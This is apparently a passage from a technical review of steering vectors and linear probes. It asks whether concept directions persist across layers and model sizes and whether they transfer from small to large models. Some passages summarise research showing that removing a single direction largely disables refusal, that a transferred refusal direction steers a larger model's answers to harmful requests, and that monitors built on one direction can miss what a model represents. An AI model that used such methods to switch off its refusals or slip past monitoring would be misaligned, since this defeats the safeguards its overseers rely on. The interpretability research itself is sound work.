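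The probe's 93% accuracy on new prompts probably comes from information in the early activations about prompt words that give away the answer. For example, a prompt that mentions Paris probably has the answer "France", and a probe can learn this association before the model has computed the answer. The paper attributes the accuracy to the probe's 2,304 dimensions, but extra width alone wouldn't produce it.

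Suppose a model of width 2 has an output matrix that scores "France" using only the first coordinate, and an early layer that records "Paris" in the second. A probe on the second coordinate would perfectly identify prompts that mention Paris. Adding to that coordinate would change the score for "France" only if a later layer copied the information into the first.

For this reason, a probe that becomes more accurate in larger models doesn't predict stronger steering. The difference in means isn't a reliable guide by itself either. Bas and Novak found a correlation of only −0.045 between separation and steering success over their 50 behaviours, although they describe separation as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another.

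A_lin won't suit every concept. In Gemma 2 2B, it stayed at zero through the first 16 layers for the study's five main types of task, and steering at the middle layer had almost no effect. Hao and colleagues' vectors for honesty and personality, however, worked best before the middle of the network. Those behaviours don't correspond to a single answer token, and later layers probably have to turn them into words.

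### Benchmarks with more concepts or sizes

Recent steering benchmarks have mainly added methods and concepts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) covers 11 models, but none has more than 8 billion parameters, and no family is represented by more than three sizes. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) call the earlier evidence on model size contradictory and compare OLMo 2 7B with OLMo 2 32B.

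The experiment used four concepts, four methods of making the vector and ten strengths. Each score was the harmonic mean of success, coherence and variety of wording, which is low if any of them is low. The 7B model scored significantly higher in 8 of the 16 combinations of concept and method, and the 32B model in 2. The other 6 were inconclusive. The 7B model also had a higher average for success alone, so the difference doesn't come only from coherence or variety.

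This is better evidence than a test at one strength, but both models received the same ten strengths, and the comparison doesn't use each model's own best strength. Deshpande and colleagues also added a vector at every layer, so OLMo 2 32B, with 64 layers, received twice as many additions as the 7B model, with 32. Its useful strengths could therefore be higher or lower than the 7B model's. All 16 combinations also use the same two models, and Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to this family.

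The method developed in *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) gave the opposite result. UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes the researchers as finding that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The method allows a different coefficient for each concept and model, which removes the problem of a fixed strength. But newer models differ from older ones in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

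The number of steerable concepts also depends heavily on how researchers extract the vectors. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) tested 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. When the vectors came from activations at one fixed token near the end of the prompt, 49.3% of concepts were steerable. Using the token at each layer that attended most to the words introducing the concept raised this to 78.2%, and the paper's full method reached about 95%. For fears, such as a fear of marriage, the success rate ranged from 9.3% to 74.5% depending on which of four fixed tokens was used.

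If the best token differs between a small model and a large one, using the same token for both could make the effect appear to grow or shrink with model size. A better method can also leave little room for scores to rise with size, since a larger model can improve on a smaller model's score of 95% by at most five points.

### Putting the effects on a common scale

Dividing the effect by the damage looks like a simple way to compare models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* does this for Gemma 2 2B, measuring damage by how much steering changes the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts (the KL divergence). The trouble is that the ratio can flatter a vector that does almost nothing:

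| Concept | Increase in target probability | Damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 |
| Europe or Asia | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
| Even or odd | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 |

The last two have nearly the same ratio of effect to KL divergence, but the effect for continents is 33 times as large. For small interventions, the effect grows roughly in proportion to the intervention strength α and the KL divergence in proportion to α², so halving the strength about doubles the ratio. It's better to set a limit on damage in advance and compare the largest effect each model reaches within that limit.

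A fair comparison would therefore:

- choose the layer and token separately for each model, on validation prompts;
- try a range of strengths, and report the length of the added vector relative to the activations;
- measure changes in log-odds as well as probabilities;
- measure coherence and accuracy on unrelated tasks at each strength;
- repeat the test with random vectors of the same length.

On this scale, the conflict between the Llama 2 and Llama 3 studies could well disappear, because the Llama 2 study measured only one steering strength and the Llama 3 study found that the larger model needed a higher strength. Confirming this would require testing Llama 2 at a range of strengths, ideally on the same behaviours. The OLMo result could also change if each model were steered at its best strength, though the 7B model's lead across several methods makes that less certain.

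Adjusting the strength can't resolve the conflict over damage in Llama 3 at +2, where coherence held up better in the 70B model than in the 8B model but MMLU scores fell further. In Pythia, output alignment keeps growing after 410M, but there is no good evidence that the effect on outputs does. Differences between concepts may matter more than model size. In Llama 3, the average peak effect was the same in both models, but peak effects varied across behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in the 8B model and 9 in the 70B model.

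## Where concept directions sit in the network and how many there are

A steering vector or difference-in-means probe is usually a single direction from a single layer. Two models can separate a concept equally well even if their best layers are at different depths, or if the separation takes several directions in one model and only one in the other. Probe accuracy alone doesn't show these differences, but they matter to anyone applying a method that worked on a small model to a larger one.

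A direction can also change within a single model, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose the direction from false to true is (1, 0) at layer 5 of a model of width 2, and later layers add (0, 3) to the activations of true statements only. By layer 10 the direction is (1, 3). A probe trained at either layer could separate the statements there, but the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.32.

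### Separation often peaks more than once

*The Concept Allocation Zone*, by the independent researcher Henry, tracks seven concepts, including credibility, negation and causation, through the layers of 35 models. The models come from eight families and have 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept. Henry computed the separation score S, described earlier, at every layer. He then divided each network into regions that each contain one peak in S, with boundaries at the lowest points between peaks.

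Separation peaked in an average of 2.20 regions per concept. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, separation for the order of events peaked at relative depths of 0.17 and 0.50. The average depends on how small a rise in separation counts as a peak. Henry's threshold was 0.5% of the highest separation in the model, which gave ten regions for the seven concepts in GPT-2 XL. A threshold of 10% gave seven regions, one per concept.

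These figures come from version 2 of the paper, published in August 2026. Version 1, from May, reported 3.4 regions per concept. In that version, Henry also claimed full support for one of the seven predictions he wrote down before his analysis, and partial support for another. In version 2 he confirms none of the seven and withdraws several other findings, including a claim that the direction changes abruptly between regions.

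When a concept had a shallow peak and a deep one, the directions at the two peaks had average cosine similarities of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. Random directions would have a similarity of about 0.02, so the two are related but far from identical. These estimates come from only 34 combinations of concept and model, with as few as four models for the credibility concept. Henry can't tell whether the peaks reflect two separate features or one direction that turns gradually. Neither direction was close to the vectors for words associated with the concept, although he had predicted that the shallow one would mostly detect those words.

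The best layer can also depend on the data. In version 2, credibility in GPT-2 XL peaks highest at layer 45 of 48. In version 1, which used an earlier set of texts, the peak was at layer 29. When Henry compared two sources of text in four models, the median shift in a concept's peak was about 9% of the network's depth. If a small model and a large one are tested on different texts, a difference of that size between them may therefore have nothing to do with model size.

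The number of peaks shows no clear relation to model size. Across 26 models, the correlation was 0.11 (p = 0.63), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.47. A sample this small has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is at least about 0.53. Pythia-160M, one of the smallest models, had 3.1 regions per concept, well above the average. Henry also found that the valleys between peaks were deep in the Qwen 2.5 family and much fainter in Gemma 2. He considers the roles of size and architecture unresolved, and tested no model above 14 billion parameters.

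### How far a direction turns

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured how much a concept's direction changes within each region, using 17 concepts and 29 models without chat training. The mean cosine similarity between the directions at a region's first and last layers was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. In 15% of concept-model pairs, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity below 0.1.

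Some of this turn could be measurement error. To check, Henry split the text pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. Across seven models, the two estimates had an average similarity of 0.970. He ran this test at the peak, where estimates are most reliable, so the error is probably larger at the start of a region. But even if the two estimates had a similarity of only 0.5 there, a direction that didn't turn at all would still give a similarity of about 0.7 between the first and last layers, so most of the turn is probably real.

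The similarity doesn't steadily increase or decrease with model size. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 0.403 at 0.5B to 0.441 at 1.5B and 0.489 at 3B, then fell to 0.351 at 7B and 0.326 at 14B. GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, both small, had the lowest values of all the models, at about 0.10. The similarity also depends on where the region boundaries fall, because a direction can change more across a wide region than across a narrow one.

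### Whether a later layer gives a better direction

Henry next tested whether it is better to take the direction from just after a region, once most of the turning is over, than from the region's peak. He removed the direction from the activations at one of these two layers and measured how much separation remained at the model's last layer. If a concept had several regions, he removed a direction for each. The layer after the region counted as better if removal there left less separation than removal at the peak.

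Henry found that the later layer was better in 69% of all combinations of concept and model. The figure was 47% for models below 500 million parameters, 80% for those between 500 million and 3 billion, and 72% for larger ones. This looks like an advantage that appears with size, but he makes no claim about scale, because the small models differ so much from one another:

| Model | Layers | Share of concepts for which the later layer was better |
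|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 6% |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 29% |
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 41% |
| OPT 350M | 24 | 76% |
| OPT 125M | 12 | 82% |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 88% |

Pythia 70M is the only model close to the small group's average of 47%. The two GPT-2 models are the only ones in which removing the direction after the region increased the final separation, which happened in 22 of their 34 combinations. Without these two models, the group's average is 64%. The number of layers doesn't explain the differences, since the three 12-layer models scored 6%, 29% and 82%.

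Larger models' scores also vary. Pythia 12B scored 94% and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 35%. Across all 29 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of parameter count was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.63. Individual scores may not be stable, since Pythia 160M's score fell from 59% to 29% when Henry repeated the measurement with the same number of text pairs.

The test also favours later layers in any model, because removing a direction near the end of the network leaves few layers in which the model could rebuild the difference. Henry therefore compared the layers just after each region with other layers at similar depths. The layers just after each region did better in 53% of cases, about what chance would give. An earlier version of this control had shown a large advantage, but mainly because it removed directions at several layers on one side of the comparison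 and at only one on the other.

A researcher could read a concept almost equally well by fitting a new direction at either of these layers. In six models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, the average AUROC of a difference-in-means direction differed by less than 0.006 between the peak and the layer after the region.

### One axis for known facts

Most of the evidence on whether a single direction is enough concerns truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found in *Truth is Universal* (2024) that the number of directions needed depends on the statements. They averaged the activations of true and false statements within each topic, so that only differences related to truth remained. For plain statements, one direction explained about 60% of this variation and each of the others much less. When they added negated statements, truth needed two dimensions.

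Vicidomini proposed in 2026 that the number of dimensions also depends on what the model knows. He took pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracted one activation from the other, and found the axis along which these differences were largest. He then compared the AUROC of this axis with that of a logistic regression probe, which can use every dimension. These are his results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B:

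| Statements | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed the common facts, but only 32% of a sample from CounterFact. Vicidomini concludes that truth is concentrated on one axis for facts the model can complete and more spread out for facts it can't.

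The evidence for this is weak. The gap grows by only 0.011 between the first two rows, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.022 that Vicidomini gives for a single AUROC with 250 pairs. The jump to 0.203 is much larger, but it comes from mixing datasets that differ in topic and format. It suggests that different kinds of statement need different directions, which could be true however well the model has learned the facts.

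A gap between the axis and the probe also doesn't show how many dimensions a concept has. In the earlier six-statement example, the concept has exactly one direction, but the best probe still outperforms that direction by cancelling an unrelated feature. Vicidomini's gap could also reflect interference from other features, even if truth had a single direction for every fact.

His larger comparison covers 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. It includes three families with more than one size (the Granite models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token):

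| Model | Facts completed | Single axis | Full probe | Gap | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 | 0.36 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 | 0.46 |
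| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 | 0.63 |

Both the axis and the probe improve with every increase in size, but the gap between them follows no consistent trend. Vicidomini states that the gap shrinks within each family as the model completes more facts. This does not hold in his figures for Qwen between 0.5B and 1.5B or for Granite. In Gemma 2 2B, the chat version completed slightly fewer facts than the base version but had a much smaller gap (0.007 compared with 0.098). The table is better evidence that truth becomes more separable with size than that it becomes more one-dimensional.

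The choice of token can also make truth look one-dimensional. Vicidomini read the activations at the full stop after each statement. When he left out the full stop and read them at the answer, the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. At that position the two activations in a pair also differ because they belong to different words, so a single axis could separate them by the answer word instead of by its truth.

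The strongest axis may not represent truth when the data include negated statements. Vicidomini mixed plain and negated pairs in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and again found the axis along which the differences were largest. This axis had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the direction that reverses under negation, but only 0.157 with the direction that separates true from false in both kinds of statement.

The two-feature example from the section on truth directions explains why. The steps are (1, b) for plain statements and (1, −b) for negated ones. With equal numbers of each, the average squared difference is 1 along the truth axis and b² along the other, so the strongest axis is truth only if b is below 1. In this model b is about 1.6. If b were 1.1 in one model and 0.9 in a larger one, that small change in the activations would switch the strongest axis from the other feature to truth.

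### Concepts spread over many directions

Gemma 2 shows how a single direction can fail even when a probe works well. Henry reports a measure called the participation ratio, which is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one axis. If the variance is equal along k axes and zero elsewhere, the ratio is k. For the differences between paired texts, it was between 20 and 78 in Gemma 2 2B and between 3 and 14 in other families.

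Probes trained on half of Gemma's text pairs classified the other half with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.999. But the difference-in-means directions from the two halves had a similarity of only 0.62 to 0.90, compared with at least 0.96 in GPT-2. Removing the estimated direction left decoding AUROC at about 0.95 in Gemma but reduced it from 0.995 to 0.64 in GPT-2.

One reason is that the direction is harder to estimate when the pairs vary along many axes. Henry fitted the similarity between directions from two independent samples of n pairs as

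cos(n) = 1 / (1 + c/n)

with c about 49 for Gemma 2 2B and 3.3 for GPT-2. A similarity of 0.95 therefore requires about 930 pairs in Gemma and 63 in GPT-2. The Gemma figure is an extrapolation, and a separate pilot suggested that it would need even more. Henry concludes that 250 pairs were too few for this family, and not that Gemma represents the concepts weakly. Because he made these measurements only on the 2B version, they say nothing about whether the spread grows with model size.

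Poor estimates of this kind also make the number of deception probes that Boxo and colleagues could remove a weak guide to the number of directions.

### Cones and circles

Refusal was once a leading example of a concept with one direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction largely disabled refusal in 13 open models. Henry summarises a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that refusal occupies multi-dimensional cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane.

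Both findings can be right, because one direction in a cone can be enough to change the output. But intervening on that direction might not affect the rest of the cone. For example, removing the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from an activation of (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is 71% as long as the original. If a larger model's cone had more dimensions than a small model's, removing one direction could work less well in the larger model, even if a probe separated refused requests from accepted ones equally well in both.

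Circular features cause a different problem, because a straight line in the plane of the circle can separate some groups of values but not others. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in at least two language models. If the seven days are equally spaced, a line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five because they are neighbours, but no line in that plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

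"One day later" has no single direction, because the model arranges the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday is 154 degrees from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero. The difference in means between days and the days that follow them is therefore the zero vector, even though the model represents the order of the days. Adding any fixed vector would move some days forward and others off the circle. Testing a larger model only for linear directions could miss a feature like this.

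### Reusing a layer or a single direction

Copying a layer number from a small model to a larger one is rarely sensible. Layer 13 is at a relative depth of 0.41 in a model with 32 layers and 0.16 in one with 80. Matching the relative depth is better but still unreliable. Vicidomini found the best truth layer halfway through Llama 3.2 1B. The same relative depth in the 3B model is layer 14, but the best layer was 10. In Granite, the best layer instead moved towards the end of the larger model. Manek found an even larger shift for evaluation awareness, from late layers to early ones.

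Choosing a slightly wrong layer may barely lower AUROC if the researcher fits a new direction there, as the comparison above suggests. But applying a direction from one layer to another layer's activations can lower it a lot. Suppose the best direction at the second layer has an AUROC of 0.99, the direction from the first layer has a similarity of 0.285 to it, and the spread within each class is the same in every direction. The first layer's direction would then have an AUROC of only about 0.75 at the second layer.

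Researchers also need to check which token they probe. Henry cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode whether a request is harmful at the last token of the instruction, but encode refusal at the last of the tokens that follow the instruction. A researcher who probed for both concepts at the same position could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't encode one of them.

A single direction is enough for most concepts in small models, but some of the exceptions matter for safety. Across 102 combinations of concept and model, Henry found a mean AUROC of 0.965 for difference-in-means directions and 0.998 for logistic regression. Most of the gap came from a minority of cases. In the 22 combinations where the difference in means scored below 0.95, logistic regression was better by 0.119 on average. The weakest results were for deception, the severity of threats, causation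 and authorization. (For deception, logistic regression also did worse than usual, so the labels may be partly to blame.)

Before relying on one direction in a larger model, a researcher can estimate it separately from two halves of the data and compare the results. Henry recommends this check for every new model, and it clearly separated Gemma 2 2B from the seven other models he tried. If the two estimates differ, the researcher can first try using more data. If they match, the researcher can remove the direction and train a new probe on what is left. If that probe scores well on new examples, a monitor or intervention based on the original direction alone would miss part of what the model represents.

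## Whether directions found in small models can be used in larger ones

In the checks above, the researcher fits a new direction in the larger model. Carrying over the small model's direction instead would test whether the two models represent the concept in corresponding ways, the last of the four senses of persistence. Even a concept that is perfectly linearly separable in both models can fail this test.

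### Two rules for moving a vector

A direction in Gemma 2 2B is a vector of 2,304 numbers, while one in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a direction from the smaller model can't be used directly in the larger one. Padding the shorter vector with 1,280 zeros would make the lengths match, but the number at a given position in one model has no particular relation to the number at the same position in the other.

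Steering vectors partly transfer without conversion between models that share an ancestor. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped them directly between versions of Qwen2.5 that have the same width and depth. Vectors from the instruction-tuned and maths versions gave the base model 38% and 32% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. The coordinates of these versions still partly line up because they all descend from one base model, unlike models trained separately.

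Researchers therefore estimate a map from the small model A to the large model B,

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why steering vectors and probes need different rules. A steering vector is a step from one activation to another, so it goes forward through M, and the offset b cancels. A probe turns an activation into a score, so B's activations have to go back to A's space first. This requires a second map, from B to A, and the transferred probe is the transpose of that map's matrix times the original weights.

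In the six-statement example from the first section, doubling the first coordinate of every activation turned the probe (1, −1) into (0.5, −1). Doubling the probe's first coordinate, as one would for a steering vector, would instead give (2, −1) and lower its AUROC from 1.0 to 0.67.

If the larger model has a third coordinate for something the small model doesn't represent, such a map also can't take any vector from the small model to it. A transferred truth direction would then miss any information about truth that the larger model stores there.

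### Learning the map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same ordinary text and record their activations at one layer each.
2. Fit M and b so that the small model's activations predict the large model's as closely as possible.
3. Multiply a direction from the small model by M and rescale it.
4. Compare its effect in the large model with that of a direction fitted there.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained the forward and backward maps together, with a penalty if one failed to undo the other. Before moving any directions, they tested the maps by running the first layers of one model, converting the activations and letting the other model finish. The table gives the error in predicting the next token:

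| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller starts, larger finishes | Larger, via the smaller's space and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits how well the combined model performs. That fits the result for the GPT-2 pair, where the combined model does about as well as GPT-2 Small. In the other two pairs, the combined model does worse than the smaller model alone, so the map must also lose the smaller model's information or put it in a form that the later layers can't use.

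### Random and unrelated directions

A transferred direction needs controls, because a map can make unrelated directions look alike. For example, a map that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.98. A fitted map can have a similar effect if a few directions in the large model have much more variance than the rest. A high similarity between a transferred honesty vector and the large model's own honesty vector therefore means little until we know how similar a transferred random vector and a transferred vector for an unrelated concept are to the large model's honesty vector.

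The text used to fit the map also matters. If it includes the examples that define the concept, the map can learn to send the small model's two class means to the large model's two class means, even if nothing else in the two models corresponds. Fitting the map on neutral text and testing it on concepts not used to fit it avoids this.

### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that models with the same tokenizer and training data always have such a map between some pair of layers, because each model's activations are a projection of one larger, shared space of features. They tested this only from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, fitting the maps on 10 million tokens of general text. For the instruction-tuned versions, part of that text came from chats.

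The clearest result concerns refusal. A difference-in-means direction was computed from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests in the small model, then transferred to the 9B model and used to steer it. GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered model's responses to harmful requests were still harmless. Over a range of steering strengths, the transferred direction had much the same effect as the 9B model's own, although the result at each strength averages only 15 responses.

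They also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer, first with its own steering vector and then with the transferred one. The correlation between the two measurements averaged 0.88 across the sets and ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

These correlations could be high even if the transferred vector did nothing, because the same model answers the same questions both times. Suppose the model's unsteered preferences vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, and its own vector shifts them by an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the transferred vector had no effect, the correlation would still be 0.97. A random vector of the same length would show how much of the 0.88 comes from the questions themselves, but Bello and colleagues don't report one for this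 test.

Two details of the method also make the results harder to interpret. The formula adds the offset b to the transferred vector, so every concept's direction contains the same added component. The method was also meant to match relative depth, but it mapped layer 20 of the 2B model, about three quarters of the way through, to layer 20 of the 9B model, about halfway through.

Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. They used the 9B model's 16,384 feature vectors to predict the 2B model's with a linear regression, and treated a total error of 114 as small. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the total before the regression is √16,384 = 128. With 3,584 unrelated predictors, the error would fall to

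128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

by chance alone. The result is therefore no evidence for the hypothesis. The most likely reason is that separately trained autoencoders number their features in different orders, so the regression paired features that have nothing to do with each other.

Oozeer and colleagues also studied the transfer of steering vectors in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). According to Bello and colleagues, that paper mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear maps, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Bello and colleagues also report that the nonlinear map was trained on the data that defined the steering vectors, which makes the paper's positive results a weaker test of the hypothesis.

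### Where transfer fails

Chen and colleagues' steering results for Gemma 2 contain the best record of failures. They computed a vector for each of 20 European languages by comparing text in that language with English text. They then steered the 9B model on 163 English prompts and counted the responses in the target language. Without steering, almost no responses were in the target language.

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
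|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the figures are 32% for the model's own vectors and 22% for the transferred ones, but transfer varies widely by language. It works almost perfectly for German and fails for Greek and Czech. For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transferred vector works far better than the 9B model's own. This suggests that something was wrong with the model's own vectors, perhaps the steering strength, and that they are a poor baseline for those languages.

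Directions for languages that are common in web text transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on OpenWebText, which is mostly English, so the map had little data on how the two models represent Greek. The Greek direction may therefore have failed to transfer because of the map's training text, even if the two models' Greek directions correspond. Fitting a map on multilingual text would test this.

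Steering towards instructions, such as writing in capitals, also transferred poorly from the 2B model to the 9B one. Chen and colleagues suspect that the map failed on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, because its training data contained none.

Probes transferred better, but over a smaller size gap. A probe trained on Pythia 70M and moved to Pythia 160M was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model, averaged over eight datasets. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features transferred badly for programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features restored their accuracy, so the features still contained the information, but the probes' original weights no longer worked with them.

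Chen and colleagues also compared structural features, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, with features for particular meanings. Structural features mostly transferred. Features for meanings tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for more specific meanings, which a map from a smaller model can't supply. If so, a specialised safety concept could be harder to transfer than a broad one such as sentiment.

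Probes may also transfer better than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using maps fitted on neutral text and the correct rule for each kind of vector. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the transferred one 0.84, the transferred probe keeps 0.34/0.40, or 85%. Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance. The three models are close in size, so these results are evidence about transfer between developers, not about scale.

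### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

The largest size gap is in *VERS*, where Vitenko (2026) moved a direction from Qwen3 1.7B into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction makes a reasoning model check its own work less. Vitenko found it with two helper models, one that describes an activation in words and one that turns a description back into an activation. At 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to express doubt, he edited the description to predict the next step of the solution instead. The direction is the average change in the rebuilt activations.

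In the 1.7B model, adding the direction at paragraph breaks shortened the output by 45.8% on the school maths questions in GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On 400 harder questions, it saved 30 to 35% of the tokens at all four model sizes. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every size. Both the shorter output and the main side effect, lower accuracy, therefore carried over between model sizes.

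The effect doesn't seem to shrink as the gap grows, but Vitenko tuned the steering strength separately for each model, so the larger models could have needed stronger steering. The gap is also narrower than the parameter counts suggest. The 235B model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, and its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, only twice as many as the 1.7B model's.

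| Source | Models | Widths | What they moved | Result in the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia 70M to 160M | 512 to 768 | Probes | Close to its own probes, except some for programming and human languages |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 2,304 to 3,584 | Language and instruction vectors | Good for a few common languages, poor for most others and for instructions |
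| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 2,304 to 3,584 | Refusal and 13 trait vectors | Similar to its own vectors, but no random control for the traits |
| Vitenko | Qwen3 1.7B to 235B | 2,048 to 4,096 | One vector for less checking | 30–35% fewer tokens, with accuracy losses on competition problems |

Bello and colleagues leave open whether directions from a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Vitenko's result makes that more plausible, but it covers only one behaviour, output length, which is a broad measure. A stronger test would transfer directions for dozens of concepts from smaller to larger models in one family and compare each direction with random and unrelated vectors at every size.

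Transferring a direction rarely saves work for a single concept, because fitting a map between the models takes millions of tokens of activations from the large model, while a few hundred labelled examples are often enough to fit the direction there directly. Transfer is more useful for components that take a lot of computation to train. Chen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for Pythia 160M with 30 to 50% less computation when they started from transferred ones.

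### The same relations in different directions

Researchers can compare two models without any map by measuring the angles between concept vectors within each model, such as the angle between honesty and kindness, and checking whether the pattern of angles is the same in both.

Two models can have the same angles between their concept directions even if the directions themselves differ. For example, rotating three vectors in a plane, at 0, 40 and 90 degrees, by 60 degrees changes where each one points but leaves the angles between them unchanged. If the angles match exactly in two models, some rotation must carry one set of vectors onto the other. But the angles don't show what that rotation would do to a concept outside the set, and a researcher still has to find a map between the models before transferring any direction.

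Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, made the largest comparison of this kind. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as admitting and hiding an error, and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of every pair. The stories are in five languages and ten genres. Each concept vector is a difference-in-means direction.

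They checked the vectors' reliability with the same split-half test that Henry used. The two versions of each vector had cosine similarities of 0.994 to 0.995, even though one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, comes from the family in which Henry found 250 text pairs too few. Smaller samples gave much less stable vectors:

| Stories per side | Median AUROC on new stories | Similarity between two independent vectors |
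|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

A vector fitted on eight stories already classifies well, but its direction is mostly noise. A researcher who compared such vectors between a small and a large model could mistake sampling noise for a change in direction. The full vectors generalised to languages, genres and story-writing models left out of the fitting, with median AUROCs of at least 0.993.

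Scherbakov and colleagues then compared the angles in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they ranked the other 1,035 by similarity and correlated the rankings between models. The median correlation was 0.987. Dispositions such as active listening matched best, and procedural concepts such as finding an exact closed-form solution matched worst, at 0.868.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the stories, since all three models were given the same ones. A classifier using only word counts separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986, so concepts whose stories share vocabulary may end up with similar vectors in any model. But after the 60 most distinctive words were replaced, eight of the ten vectors tested still had a similarity of at least 0.94 to the originals. Computing the same table of similarities from word counts alone would show how much the models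 add beyond vocabulary.

The study does not test the effect of scale, because its three models (six counting base and instruction-tuned versions) all have 8 or 9 billion parameters. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that one of the three can stand in for the others on broad questions about how concepts are arranged. That may be right at this size, but it is no reason to let an 8B model stand in for one with 400 billion parameters.

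### Emotion concepts in Claude

The most detailed study of concept vectors in a large commercial model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories.

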